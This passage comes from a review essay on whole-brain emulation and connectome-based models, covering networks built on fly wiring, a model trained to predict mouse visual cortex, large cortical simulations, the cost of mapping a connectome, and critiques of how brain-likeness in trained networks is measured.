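The result is much weaker evidence about how flies walk. A trained encoder compresses the body's sensations into one short list of numbers and sends the same list to every sensory neuron, whether that neuron serves smell, sight or touch in the animal. The map has no nerve cord, so a trained decoder moves the legs. FlyGM also treats glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues found that their brain model worked properly only if glutamate was inhibitory. The digital sphinx showed that even worm wiring can produce a realistic fly gait with a suitable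 decoder. FlyGM's advantage over its controls suggests that fly wiring helps a network learn this task, but not that the trained network uses the wiring as a fly does.

### Learning to add and to describe sensations

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, trained a network on tasks that no fly has evolved to solve. They used the connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, but kept only the list of which neurons connect to which. Starting from random values, training set the strength and sign of every connection. The input and output links were fixed, so a trained decoder could not solve the tasks in place of the network.

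For the first task, the network had to add two numbers whose sum was at most 100. It trained on 3,584 sums and was tested on 792 others, with a + b and b + a counted as the same sum. The fly wiring averaged 92.77 percent correct over four training runs, while rewired controls averaged 67.93 percent over eight runs on three graphs. This gap is more interesting than the accuracy itself, because addition is trivial for an ordinary computer program. The results varied considerably, and the worst run with the fly wiring reached only 78.79 percent.

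For the language task, Cho and colleagues stimulated sensory neurons from the legs and trained a separate network to describe the events using a vocabulary of 100 words. A typical answer was that strong pressure on one leg came before weak movement on another. The test used pairs of sensations that had not occurred together in training. Each item had two scenes that differed only in the order of events, and a matching description for each. The network passed an item only if it rated both correct pairings of scene and description as more probable than both wrong ones. Random scores would pass one time in six.

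| Comparison | Fly wiring | Rewired controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 92.77% | 67.93% |
| Language, average over four placements of the word inputs and outputs | 61.59% | 44.17% |
| Language, one placement, 20 rewired graphs | 71.35% | 46.56% |
| Language, smaller set of test items | 60.94% | 41.80% |
| The same items with the sensations shuffled | 19.27% | 13.02% |

The results with shuffled sensations show that the network used its sensory input rather than just producing plausible sentences. The real graph outscored all 20 rewired ones, the best of which reached 58.85 percent. A dense network with about the same number of trained connections scored 8.72 percent, but it had only 5,058 units, so its low score may be due more to its small size than to its wiring.

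These controls are stronger than FlyGM's in one respect, since both kinds of graph started with random strengths and no synapse counts. But rewiring removed some general features of the connectome. About 30 percent of the connections in the fly are matched by one in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5 percent in the rewired graphs. Paths from the senses to the outputs are also longer in the fly. An engineered network with many two-way connections might do equally well, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they need controls that preserve such features.

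The researchers' settings may also have favoured the fly wiring. They developed their method with one placement of the word inputs and outputs. At that placement, the fly wiring scored about 10 percentage points above its average over all four placements, while the rewired graphs scored only about 2 points above theirs. This could have happened because the researchers adjusted their settings mainly on the real wiring, but one placement is too few to tell. Such tuning probably does not explain the whole gap, because the fly wiring also led at the other placements.

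The language network is also relevant to where motives come from. In some of its training text, the researchers wrote rules saying that taste means food to approach and that pressure means "pain and danger" and a place to avoid. If the network associates pressure with danger, it learned this from their text, even though its wiring comes from an animal that has its own reasons to flee.

### Parameters inherited from the real wiring

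A further comparison found no advantage for the real wiring once both wirings had an equal start. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained the motion network of Lappalainen and colleagues to report the direction of a moving edge. At first, both the real wiring and a random graph started with parameters from a network already trained on the real wiring. After five training steps, the loss was 0.514 for the real wiring and 0.698 for the random graph. When both started from the same random parameters, the difference shrank to 0.002, in favour of the random graph.

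The neurons in the random graph were still slightly more active, a possible inefficiency. That difference disappeared when Dhiman replaced the random graph with a rewired control. The average loss across five rewired graphs was 0.517, compared with 0.516 for the connectome.

This is good evidence that inherited parameters can produce a false advantage, but weak evidence that fly wiring doesn't help learning. Dhiman trained the networks for only 5 or 10 steps, whereas the original network trained for about 250,000. The target was a direction written as two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, for evenly spaced angles. If the loss is the usual average over both coordinates, a network that always outputs zero would have a loss of 0.5. None of the networks had done noticeably better than that, so there was hardly any learning to compare. Dhiman also made only about 0.17 swaps per connection. Each swap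 changes two connections, so at least two thirds of the original wiring remained. Cho and colleagues made five swaps per connection, which left less than 1 percent of the original wiring.

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) shows the problem of inherited parameters more directly, using a wiring diagram that is almost as good as the real one by construction. Liu reflected every connection in the motion network, so that an input that had come from two columns to the left now came from two columns to the right. This is equivalent to turning the eye upside down. The mirrored network can therefore do nearly as well as the original if the decoder learns to reverse its answers.

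| Wiring | Error with inherited parameters | Error after 20,000 rounds of retraining | Best error known to be achievable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 5.25 | 5.33 | 5.25 |
| Mirrored | 7.01 | 5.60 | 5.36 |
| Connections scrambled in space | 5.74 | 5.47 | Unknown |

A network that always output zero motion would have an error of 5.77. In all 50 trained networks, the mirrored wiring with inherited parameters had a higher error than that, and a higher error than wiring whose spatial pattern Liu had destroyed. Retraining for 20,000 rounds narrowed the gap but did not change the order. In the one network that Liu retrained for 100,000 rounds, the order depended on when training stopped. Retraining every wiring from the real network's trained parameters is therefore not a fair test, even if each gets the same amount of training.

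### Three ways to tune a model

The same problem affects models that researchers adjust by hand. Modellers choose values for the unmeasured physiology that make the real wiring work, and often reuse them for shuffled wiring. The untrained simulations of the fly's nervous system were compared with rewired controls in this way, so some of those controls might have done better with values of their own. Liu compares this practice with two alternatives:

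- Shared tuning finds physiology with which the real wiring performs the task, then gives the same physiology to the shuffled wiring.
- Separate tuning finds the best physiology for each wiring.
- Data-constrained tuning also finds the best physiology for each wiring, but considers only values that agree with measurements from living flies.

Shared tuning can create an advantage where none exists. Suppose that two wirings are equally good on average, and that a modeller tries many settings but keeps only those in which the real wiring scores well. Some of these settings happen to suit the real wiring better than the other one, so the real wiring comes out ahead. If the scores follow a bell curve, Liu shows that the expected size of the false advantage is

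σ(1 − ρ)λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across settings, and ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. The factor λ depends on how selective the modeller is. It equals the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share of settings kept. If the modeller keeps the better half, the cut-off is at the centre of the curve, where the height is 0.399, so λ = 0.399 / 0.5 ≈ 0.80. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the false advantage is

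0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.80 ≈ 0.04

Keeping only the best tenth raises λ to about 1.75 and the false advantage to about 0.09. If the two wirings respond the same way to every setting, ρ is 1 and the bias vanishes.

Liu checked the formula with placebo comparisons, in which one shuffled wiring was used in place of the real one. Shared tuning favoured this substitute in all six kinds of shuffle, by about 0.016 in models of odour learning and by as much as 0.18 in models of the fly's internal compass. The formula predicted these biases to within 40 percent.

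### When the Kenyon cells' wiring helps

Liu's main example is a model of the mushroom body that learns to associate 60 odours, one after another, with reward or punishment. Its score is the share of associations it still gets right at the end. Liu tried 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured quantities, and compared the real connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons with connections shuffled among the Kenyon cells.

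| Tuning | Advantage of the real Kenyon-cell outputs | Advantage of separate reward and punishment dopamine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | +0.09 | +0.22 |
| Separate | +0.09 | +0.40 |
| Data-constrained | −0.09 | +0.22 |

The reversal depends on how many of the active Kenyon cells are α′β′ cells, one of three main subtypes. In this model, the outputs of α′β′ cells are less useful than average for remembering odours, so the real wiring does worse as more of them become active. Shuffling mixes the outputs of all three subtypes, so the number of active α′β′ cells barely affects the shuffled wiring. Settings in which the real model learns well tend to have few active α′β′ cells, and a modeller who tunes the model until it works will usually choose those settings.

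Living flies seem to have many. The α′β′ cells make up 17.7 percent of Kenyon cells, and earlier experiments found them to be the most excitable subtype, so their share of the active cells should be higher than that. Liu used this as the constraint on the data-constrained comparison. Imaging gives a more specific figure. An average odour activates about 30 percent of α′β′ cells, 10 percent of the αβ subtype and 7 percent of the γ subtype. With the numbers of cells in the connectome, the α′β′ share is

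0.30 × 917 / (0.30 × 917 + 0.10 × 1,771 + 0.07 × 2,489) ≈ 0.44

When Liu ran the model with shares between 0.34 and 0.50, the real wiring learned adequately in only 1 of 120 settings, and its memory was close to chance. The shuffled wiring learned in 34 percent of them. Flies do learn odours, so the model is probably missing something, such as inhibition that differs between subtypes. If so, neither the deficit of 0.09 nor the earlier advantage of 0.09 can be attributed to the fly.

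The reversal looks fairly solid as a result about the model. Liu wrote down four predictions before repeating the analysis with new settings and new shuffles, and all four held. But the size of the data-constrained estimate is uncertain, because it comes from only a few settings in which the model both learns and has a realistic share of α′β′ cells.

Two claims about wiring held under every kind of tuning that Liu could apply. One is that flies learn better because dopamine neurons for reward and for punishment reach different parts of the mushroom body. Mixing these connections reduced memory under all three kinds of tuning. But the result comes from the same flawed model, and the comparison means little at the α′β′ share that imaging implies, because the model hardly learns with the real wiring at that share.

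The other concerns the fly's compass, a ring of neurons in which a bump of activity marks the fly's heading. In Liu's model of 155 compass neurons, the real wiring could hold the bump steady in the dark in 42 percent of 400 settings, while fully rewired versions never could. The advantage remained when Liu tuned each wiring separately, but there were no independent measurements to constrain the tuning. Liu also cites work in which shuffled compass wiring could hold a heading after each neuron's excitability had been trained, though not as a bump on a ring. The real wiring therefore seems necessary for holding a heading as a bump on a ring, but not for holding a heading in some other form.

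FlyGM and the addition and language networks come closest to separate tuning, because each wiring learned its own parameters. Inherited parameters therefore can't explain their results, which are better evidence than Dhiman's ten training steps that fly wiring can help a network learn. The results support a claim about fly wiring as an architecture, but showing that the same wiring helps a living fly would require data-constrained tuning. That tuning would rule out most of what these networks learned, since their trained values don't have to match anything in the animal.

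## Networks trained to predict the mouse visual cortex

The networks with fly wiring are built from anatomy and used to predict activity. Researchers can also train a functional copy on neural activity, as Simeon and colleagues did with the worm. This doesn't require a wiring diagram. A leading functional copy predicts how tens of thousands of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to films that weren't in its training data, but it can't predict how the other neurons would behave if one died. Simulations built from individual cells can produce such a prediction, although nobody knows how accurate it would be.

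### The four parts of the model

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice for *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. Each mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched films while a microscope imaged a calcium sensor in its excitatory neurons. The microscope scanned each neuron six or seven times a second, so the data are estimates of each neuron's activity rather than records of single spikes.

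The network that learned to predict this activity has four parts:

- The perspective module computes which part of the picture fell on which part of the retina. It uses the position of the pupil to estimate how the eye had rotated, then traces rays of light from the eye to the monitor.
- The modulation module converts the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which vary with its alertness, into eight numbers that stand for its current state.
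- The core takes in the output of both modules and does most of the computation. Its filters detect patterns in space and time, and recurrent layers carry information from one moment to the next. At every point in the visual field it produces 512 numbers, called features.
- The readout converts these features into a prediction for each recorded neuron.

For one neuron, the readout is

r = exp(w · h + b)

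where *r* is the predicted activity, *h* is the list of 512 features at the point in the visual field to which the neuron responds, *w* is a list of 512 weights, and *b* is a constant. With two coordinates for the point, each neuron has 515 numbers of its own. All the neurons share the core.

Training adjusts the four parts together to minimise the sum of

r − y log r

over all neurons and moments, where *y* is the measured activity. The slope of this expression with respect to *r* is 1 − y/r, which is zero when *r* equals *y*, so the loss is lowest when the prediction matches the measurement. It also penalises a given error less when the neuron is very active, which suits neurons because their activity varies more at high rates. When Wang and colleagues used the ordinary squared error instead, accuracy fell by 9.6 percent.

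The builders could make these networks without knowing how the cortex computes anything. They needed to know some optics and two facts about visual neurons: each one responds to a limited part of the scene, and alertness affects its response.

### Accuracy on new films, mice and patterns

A neuron responds a little differently each time a mouse sees the same film, so even a perfect model's predictions wouldn't correlate perfectly with the neuron's average response over a few viewings. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the model's correlation with the recordings by the highest correlation a perfect model could be expected to reach. On recordings from an earlier study, their network scored 25 to 46 percent higher than the previous best model. They attribute most of the improvement to having more training data. Removing the perspective or modulation module reduced accuracy by less than 3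 percent.

To find out how much mice have in common, the team trained one core on over 900 minutes of recordings of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three parts to new mice. Less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse was then enough for the typical neuron's score to pass 0.65, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

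A score of 0.65 means the model accounts for only about 42 percent (0.65²) of the repeatable variation in a neuron's response. The test also averages over viewings, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts differences between viewings. And the model can't predict the responses of an unrecorded neuron, because each neuron needs its own readout.

The model was trained only on natural films, but it also did well at predicting responses to still photographs, flashing dots, drifting striped patches and moving noise. Wang and colleagues used the noise to measure which orientation each neuron prefers, first in the mouse and then in the model. For the 11 percent of neurons that the model predicted to be most selective, the two measurements typically differed by 4 degrees. This is good evidence that the network learned something general about how these neurons process images, rather than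 just memorising which film scenes excite them.

### Joining the model to the wiring

In 1979 Francis Crick used the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons as an example of what was impossible to ask for. The MICrONS project has produced what *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* calls a first draft of this data. The team recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons in one mouse, then cut up the same tissue and imaged it with electron microscopes. In an earlier study of this kind, researchers traced a thousand synapses by hand to map the connections between 29 neurons.

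The living mouse could watch films for only a limited time, but once researchers had fitted the functional model to it, they could test the model on new films even after the mouse had died. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) gave the model 250 new film clips and calculated how similarly each pair of neurons responded. They checked this method against long recordings from other mice and found that it measured similarity more accurately than direct recordings of responses to six clips, which was all that the MICrONS data provided.

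Ding and colleagues then asked whether neurons that respond alike are more likely to connect. Such neurons might connect only because they lie close together, so the team compared each neuron's partners with "bystanders", cells whose dendrites (the branches that receive signals) came within 5 micrometres of the neuron's axon without forming a synapse. Most such encounters don't lead to a connection. Within the primary visual cortex, an axon makes only about 1.1 synapses per millimetre of dendrite that it passes this closely.

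The connected neurons responded more alike than the unconnected ones did. The model's readout also separated what a neuron responds to (its 512 weights) from where in the visual field it responds (its two coordinates). Axons tended to run alongside dendrites of cells that were similar to their own neuron in both respects. But among cells an axon could reach, only similarity in the 512 weights made a synapse more likely. Cells that received input from the same neuron also resembled one another more than this rule alone would predict.

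Ding and colleagues found the same preference for similar partners using the direct recordings, so the result doesn't depend on the model being right. But some of the effects are very small. The correlation between two connected cells' similarity and the size of their synapse was 0.032, so similarity explains about 0.1 percent of the variation in size. The analysis also covers the outgoing connections of only 148 neurons, all from one mouse. The functional model's predictions are therefore statistically related to the wiring, but they are far from enough to reconstruct it.

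### Predicting the loss of a neuron

Because of the readout equation, the model also cannot simulate how losing one neuron would affect the others. It predicts each neuron's activity from the features in the core, and no neuron's activity feeds into another's. Deleting a neuron from the model therefore removes one prediction and leaves the others unchanged. In a living mouse, the cells that received the deleted neuron's signals would lose some of their input. Wang and colleagues' "lesion" experiments tested the software's design by removing whole modules of the network, a procedure with no counterpart in the animal.

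Adding connections between the model's neurons wouldn't be enough to solve this. If neurons A and B are always active together, A might be exciting B, or a third neuron might be exciting both. Removing A would quieten B only in the first case, but recordings of an undisturbed brain could look the same in both. Zanichelli and colleagues argue more generally that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters, and call for experiments that stimulate or silence chosen neurons. Randi and colleagues' simulation of the worm is more informative here because they built it from the measured effects of stimulating one neuron at a time.

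The mouse model can predict the effects of a different intervention, changing what the mouse sees. Researchers have used such models to compute the image that should most excite a particular neuron, then confirmed the prediction by showing the mouse that image. So the model has learned how images on the screen causally affect each neuron, but not how neurons affect one another.

### Building a cortex from its cells

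The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram founded in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, took the opposite approach. It aimed to simulate a rodent's brain, and eventually a human's, from detailed models of its cells. The team measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of neurons in slices of rat brain, then built digital versions and packed them into a virtual block of tissue. They had no connectome, so they placed synapses where axons and dendrites came close together and removed some until their numbers matched measurements from real tissue.

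The project's best-known result, published in 2015, was a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team reported that it reproduced a range of laboratory findings without further tuning. It also switched abruptly between synchronised and unsynchronised activity when the team changed conditions such as the calcium level. But the MICrONS findings suggest a weakness in the method, which relies on proximity to determine connections. If a real neuron's connections to the cells within reach depend on what those cells respond to, the model can have the right number of synapses and still connect the wrong cells.

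Markram also helped found the Human Brain Project, which the European Union backed from 2013 to 2023. He had said in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's direction and management. The project then shifted towards shared software and data for brain research, and it ended without producing a simulated human brain.

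The Allen Institute and Japanese researchers have since simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. According to GeekWire (2025), the model has nearly 10 million neurons, each divided into hundreds of compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* explains that the researchers used databases of cell types and connections in the mouse brain. The model is therefore a composite of many mice, and its individual synapses don't come from a connectome.

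The Fugaku simulation is new in the detail of each cell and in running so many detailed cells at a tolerable speed, not in its number of neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a much older mouse-scale model with 8 million neurons and 6,300 synapses per neuron, which ran on 4,096 processors. The Fugaku model has fewer than 3,000 synapses per neuron. *CerebroSim* (2026) gives an estimated 7.31 quadrillion operations per second for the Fugaku run, less than 2 percent of what the computer can do on standard tests. That fits Zanichelli and colleagues' view that memory and communication between processors now limit mammalian simulations more than computing power does.

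Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that being able to run such a large model doesn't mean it is complete or accurate. The model leaves out neuromodulators and the way experience changes the brain's wiring. Its main weakness is its lack of detailed sensory input, which the functional copy handles best.

| | Functional copy of visual cortex | Fugaku simulation of cortex |
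| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of its numbers | Recordings of particular neurons in particular mice | Databases pooled from many mice |
| Response to a new film | Predicts it fairly well | Lacks the detailed sensory input |
| Effect of deleting a neuron | None on other neurons, by design | Can compute one, of unknown accuracy |

### The price of a whole mouse connectome

A better simulation would start from the measured wiring of one mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping it would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing errors, and would take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that the correction alone would take around 100,000 person-years. Experience with MICrONS makes this plausible. E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit that develops a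 competing method, says that tracing about 1,500 of the MICrONS mouse's neurons took over a million manual fixes. At that rate, a whole brain would need almost 50 billion fixes.

Schons now thinks the job could take about five years and cost $100 million. He expects savings from tissue swelling and light microscopy, from E11 Bio's protein "barcodes", which give each neuron its own colour, and from the tracing tool PATHFINDER. Better tracing software alone wouldn't bring the cost that low. If PATHFINDER cuts correction work eightyfold, as Schons says, Wellcome's $7–21 billion estimate for that work falls to roughly $90–260 million, which is still most of his budget or more. The barcodes would have to remove much of the remaining work, and nobody has yet used them on a whole mouse brain.

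Researchers would still need the recordings even if a connectome were cheap. Wellcome recommends also mapping many smaller pieces of mouse brain in which researchers have recorded activity or labelled molecules.

### Emulation or trained AI

Wang and colleagues made their functional copy with ordinary AI methods. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions it is a simulation, because it reproduces the cortex's outputs but not what causes them inside the cortex. But its information comes from brains, and some of it is specific to one animal. When the MICrONS team recorded the same neuron in two sessions, the two sets of readout weights resembled each other more than those of neighbouring neurons did.

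A network trained to predict the mouse visual cortex may be enough to preserve how its neurons respond to images. A researcher studying a stroke or a drug also needs the connections between neurons, which requires something closer to an emulation.

The model preserves almost nothing of the mouse's motives. Its inputs include running speed and pupil size, so its predictions can reflect the mouse's alertness, but it doesn't model what makes the mouse run. A functional copy trained on more of the brain and on free behaviour might reproduce an animal's choices as well as its vision. Like the diary-trained language model, though, it would have to fill in whatever its training data left out. The mouse model's success with unfamiliar patterns is mildly encouraging, but all of those tests used mice passively watching a screen, so they don't show whether a copy trained on well-fed mice would predict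 what a starving one does.

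## Trained networks that come to resemble brains

Wang and colleagues' network resembles the mouse visual cortex because they trained it on recordings from that cortex. Other networks resemble brains without being trained on brain data. Networks trained to name the objects in photographs predict how a monkey's neurons respond to the same photographs. Networks trained to keep track of their position have developed units that look like a rat's navigation cells, and language models predict activity in the human brain areas that process language. The resemblance is real in all three cases, but quite different mechanisms can produce similar activity, so it doesn't show that the networks learned the brain's own solutions. If they had, training would be another way to obtain what brain copiers measure.

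### How a likeness score is computed

A likeness score measures how well a network's internal activity predicts a brain's activity. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, use a typical procedure. Their recordings come from the ventral stream, the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They include 88 electrodes in V4, an area midway along the pathway, and 168 in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), near its end. The monkeys looked at 2,560 images. To score a network, the researchers

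1. show it the same images and record the activity of every unit in one of its layers;
2. find, for each electrode, the weighted sum of those units that best fits the recorded responses to 90 percent of the images;
3. use that sum to predict the responses to the other 10 percent, correlate the predictions with the recordings, and repeat this ten times with different splits;
4. divide the result by the highest score that a model could reach.

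Researchers leave the network unchanged but fit new weights for every electrode, much as Wang and colleagues' readout does for every neuron. This fitting greatly improves the network's predictions. A layer with thousands of units can predict an electrode's signal well even if no single unit behaves like a neuron. Researchers also choose which layer to compare. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) notes that Brain-Score, a widely used public benchmark, reports only the best-matching layer for each brain region.

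Representational similarity analysis compares a network with a brain region without fitting weights between them. Researchers measure how differently the network responds to each pair of images, do the same for the brain region, and correlate the two sets of differences.

Scores from different procedures are hard to compare. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT with a single object-recognition network. Gokce and Schrimpf's scores for visual areas level off at about 0.48.

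### Better recognition without a better match

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it tended to predict the responses of IT neurons. Their best network accounted for about half of the repeatable variation in those responses, although it had learned only from images. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that it predicted the neurons better than a network trained directly on the recordings. These results suggested that the task of recognising objects had shaped this part of the brain. They also raised the hope that engineers would produce better brain models simply by building better image classifiers.

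For several years, networks that were better at recognizing images also matched IT better. Then *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, 2023) reported that the trend had reversed, and Linsley and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 with hundreds of networks. The match to IT improved until networks scored about 70 percent on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photographs, then declined. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperforms people on a version of this test, predicts IT no better than a small network from 2019.

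Linsley and colleagues think the newer networks rely on different parts of the picture than people do. They built an online game in which people highlight the regions that help them recognise an object, then compared these regions with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest network accounted for about half of the variation in the regions people highlighted. More accurate networks matched people less well because they made more use of backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. When the team trained networks to rely on the regions people had highlighted, the match to IT improved, but this required information from people that the photographs and labels had not supplied.

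Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions and found a plateau instead of a decline. If *C* is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, their fitted curves are

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

The behavioural score measures whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do. More training can't raise the neural score above 0.48, but on this trend the behavioural score eventually approaches a perfect 1. Halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computation (2^(1/0.06)), so predicting a perfect score means extrapolating far beyond the data.

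Linsley and colleagues tested many networks trained on huge collections of internet images, which may be why they found a decline where Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau. Either way, better object recognition no longer produces a better model of the brain. The behavioural results are also compatible, because a network can make the same mistakes as a monkey while relying on different parts of the picture.

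Gokce and Schrimpf found that convolutional networks, whose design builds in some assumptions about images, match the brain's visual areas fairly well even before training. Training can bring the order of a network's layers closer to the order of those areas. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, the same layer of an untrained network matched both V4 and the earlier area V1, while most trained networks matched V4 with a later layer than V1.

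### Different networks with the same score

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, tested how much can be concluded from a high score. They compared 47 vision networks with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos. The best networks included one trained to predict hidden parts of videos, one trained to match pictures with captions, and one trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. Their scores were often too close to tell apart. With fitted weights, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

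Taken at face value, that would make these networks as brain-like as a brain. Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. They took one region in one person's brain and calculated its similarity to every visual region in another person's:

pattern = [similarity to V1, similarity to V2, …, similarity to region N]

Each brain region resembles the other regions to differing degrees, and this pattern varies little between people. A network layer that really corresponds to V4, for example, should resemble the other regions about as much as V4 does. Even top-ranked networks often failed this test, and networks with equivalent scores on the older test differed sharply on it. The older scores are adequate for choosing a network that predicts brain activity, but they are weak evidence that the network computes as the brain does.

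The new test still compares patterns of activity, so passing it wouldn't prove that the mechanisms are the same. Behaviour provides a separate check. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) trained classifiers on the output of models of several visual areas. The classifier based on the model of V2, a fairly early area, coped best with distorted pictures and made the most human-like errors. This suggests that resembling the brain at an early stage of vision can make a network's errors more like people's.

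### Grid cells and the choices behind them

Rats and other mammals use grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, to keep track of their position. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular lattice. A place cell, which is in the hippocampus, typically fires at only one or a few places. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and the lattice spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

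This arrangement suits path integration, the process of working out one's position from one's movements. When a rat takes a step north, the active cell and the step together determine which cell in the module should fire next, wherever the rat is in the room. Combining modules also saves neurons. On a line, a module that repeats every three steps and another that repeats every four can distinguish 12 positions with 3 + 4 = 7 cells, whereas place cells with one location each would need 12.

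In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to estimate position from speed and turns, a task called path integration, and found units with grid-like activity in one of its layers. They then used the network in an artificial agent that learned to navigate mazes and take shortcuts. The grid-like units seemed to show that any system that learns path integration will develop grid cells. The team wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

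Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this claim in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres in a 2.2-metre square room, but few developed grid-like units. The test was lenient, since a network counted if it had just one sufficiently grid-like unit. The researchers also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

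Whether grids developed depended mostly on how the modellers encoded position in the network's output. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop grids, and neither did networks trained to activate simulated place cells with a simple bump of activity around one location. Grids appeared when each simulated place cell also had a ring of suppressed activity around the bump, which real place cells lack. The ring gives the training targets a preferred spacing, which the network then reproduces. Schaeffer and colleagues could set the spacing of the grid by changing the width of the bump. Each network also developed only one grid module, whereas a rat has several.

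Banino's network used simple bumps but relied on dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that without dropout, grids disappeared from this kind of network, though it could still track its position. Grid-like units can also appear without path integration. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) found square grids in a navigation network that had no memory.

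Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grids had appeared in exactly the cases their theory predicted. They set out the theory in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, which explains why a network whose units cannot have negative activity should form triangular lattices. They also report that their trained networks fit recordings from real neurons better than hand-designed models do.

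*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) answered that this theory was about the training targets, not path integration. A simple network given no information about movement can also form grids if trained to reproduce those targets. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that this undermines the original claim, because predicting when grids appear doesn't make the required targets realistic.

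They also warn about likeness scores. A network can predict neurons better simply because its activity is more varied, which gives the fitted weights more patterns to combine. One measure of this variety is the effective dimensionality,

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction of the network's activity. If 100 directions vary equally, D is 100, and if one direction dominates, D is close to 1. Studies of navigation in mice, vision in monkeys and hearing in people all found that scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of D. That doesn't prove that variety causes the high scores, but it offers an explanation that doesn't require the network to work like a brain.

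### The same cells with another mechanism

By 2026 the field had moved closer to agreement. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) conclude that grid cells emerge when a network has to track its position (path integration), represent many positions accurately, and keep its activity low and never negative. Without path integration, models can produce triangular lattices, but some are rotated by 30 degrees relative to others, which doesn't happen in animals. Adding path integration aligns them.

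Several modules appear only if the training objective stops rewarding the network for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that produce aligned modules this way without having them built in, their own and one from Schaeffer's group, so this part of the account still needs wider testing. Schaeffer was one of the main critics of the original claim, yet his group also obtained grids from training, using a richer set of pressures.

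Trained networks that develop grid cells may use them differently from brains. In the leading model of the rat's brain, grid cells pass activity to cells that respond to both position and direction of movement. Those cells pass it back to grid cells shifted in that direction, so the active spot moves across the module as the rat moves through the room. Connections inferred from the timing of real neurons' spikes match this arrangement. In standard trained networks, other units track movement. They fire in parallel bands across the room, with each population tracking movement along one direction, and the network can still track its position without its grid cells. The grid cells alone would not reveal this difference, but Dorrell and Whittington conclude that brains and these networks seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms.

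### Language models and the language network

The human language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond strongly when a person reads or listens to speech but much less during arithmetic or music. To compare a language model with this network, researchers scan people as they read sentences, give the model the same sentences, and fit weighted sums of the model's internal activity to the scans.

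In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models in this way. The best models predicted nearly all of the repeatable variation in two of three data sets, but far less in the third. Models better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better. Greta Tuckute and colleagues later used a model fitted to brain scans to find sentences that should increase or reduce activity in the language network. Scans of new volunteers confirmed the predictions, so the fitted model also worked for new sentences and new people.

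The near-perfect scores were misleading, though. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that brain recordings made close together in time tend to be similar. If researchers split the sentences at random, many test sentences will have been recorded close in time to sentences used for fitting. With such splits, a feature that encoded little more than which sentences were close together in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. With a fairer split, an untrained model explained nothing beyond the effects of sentence length and position in the passage.

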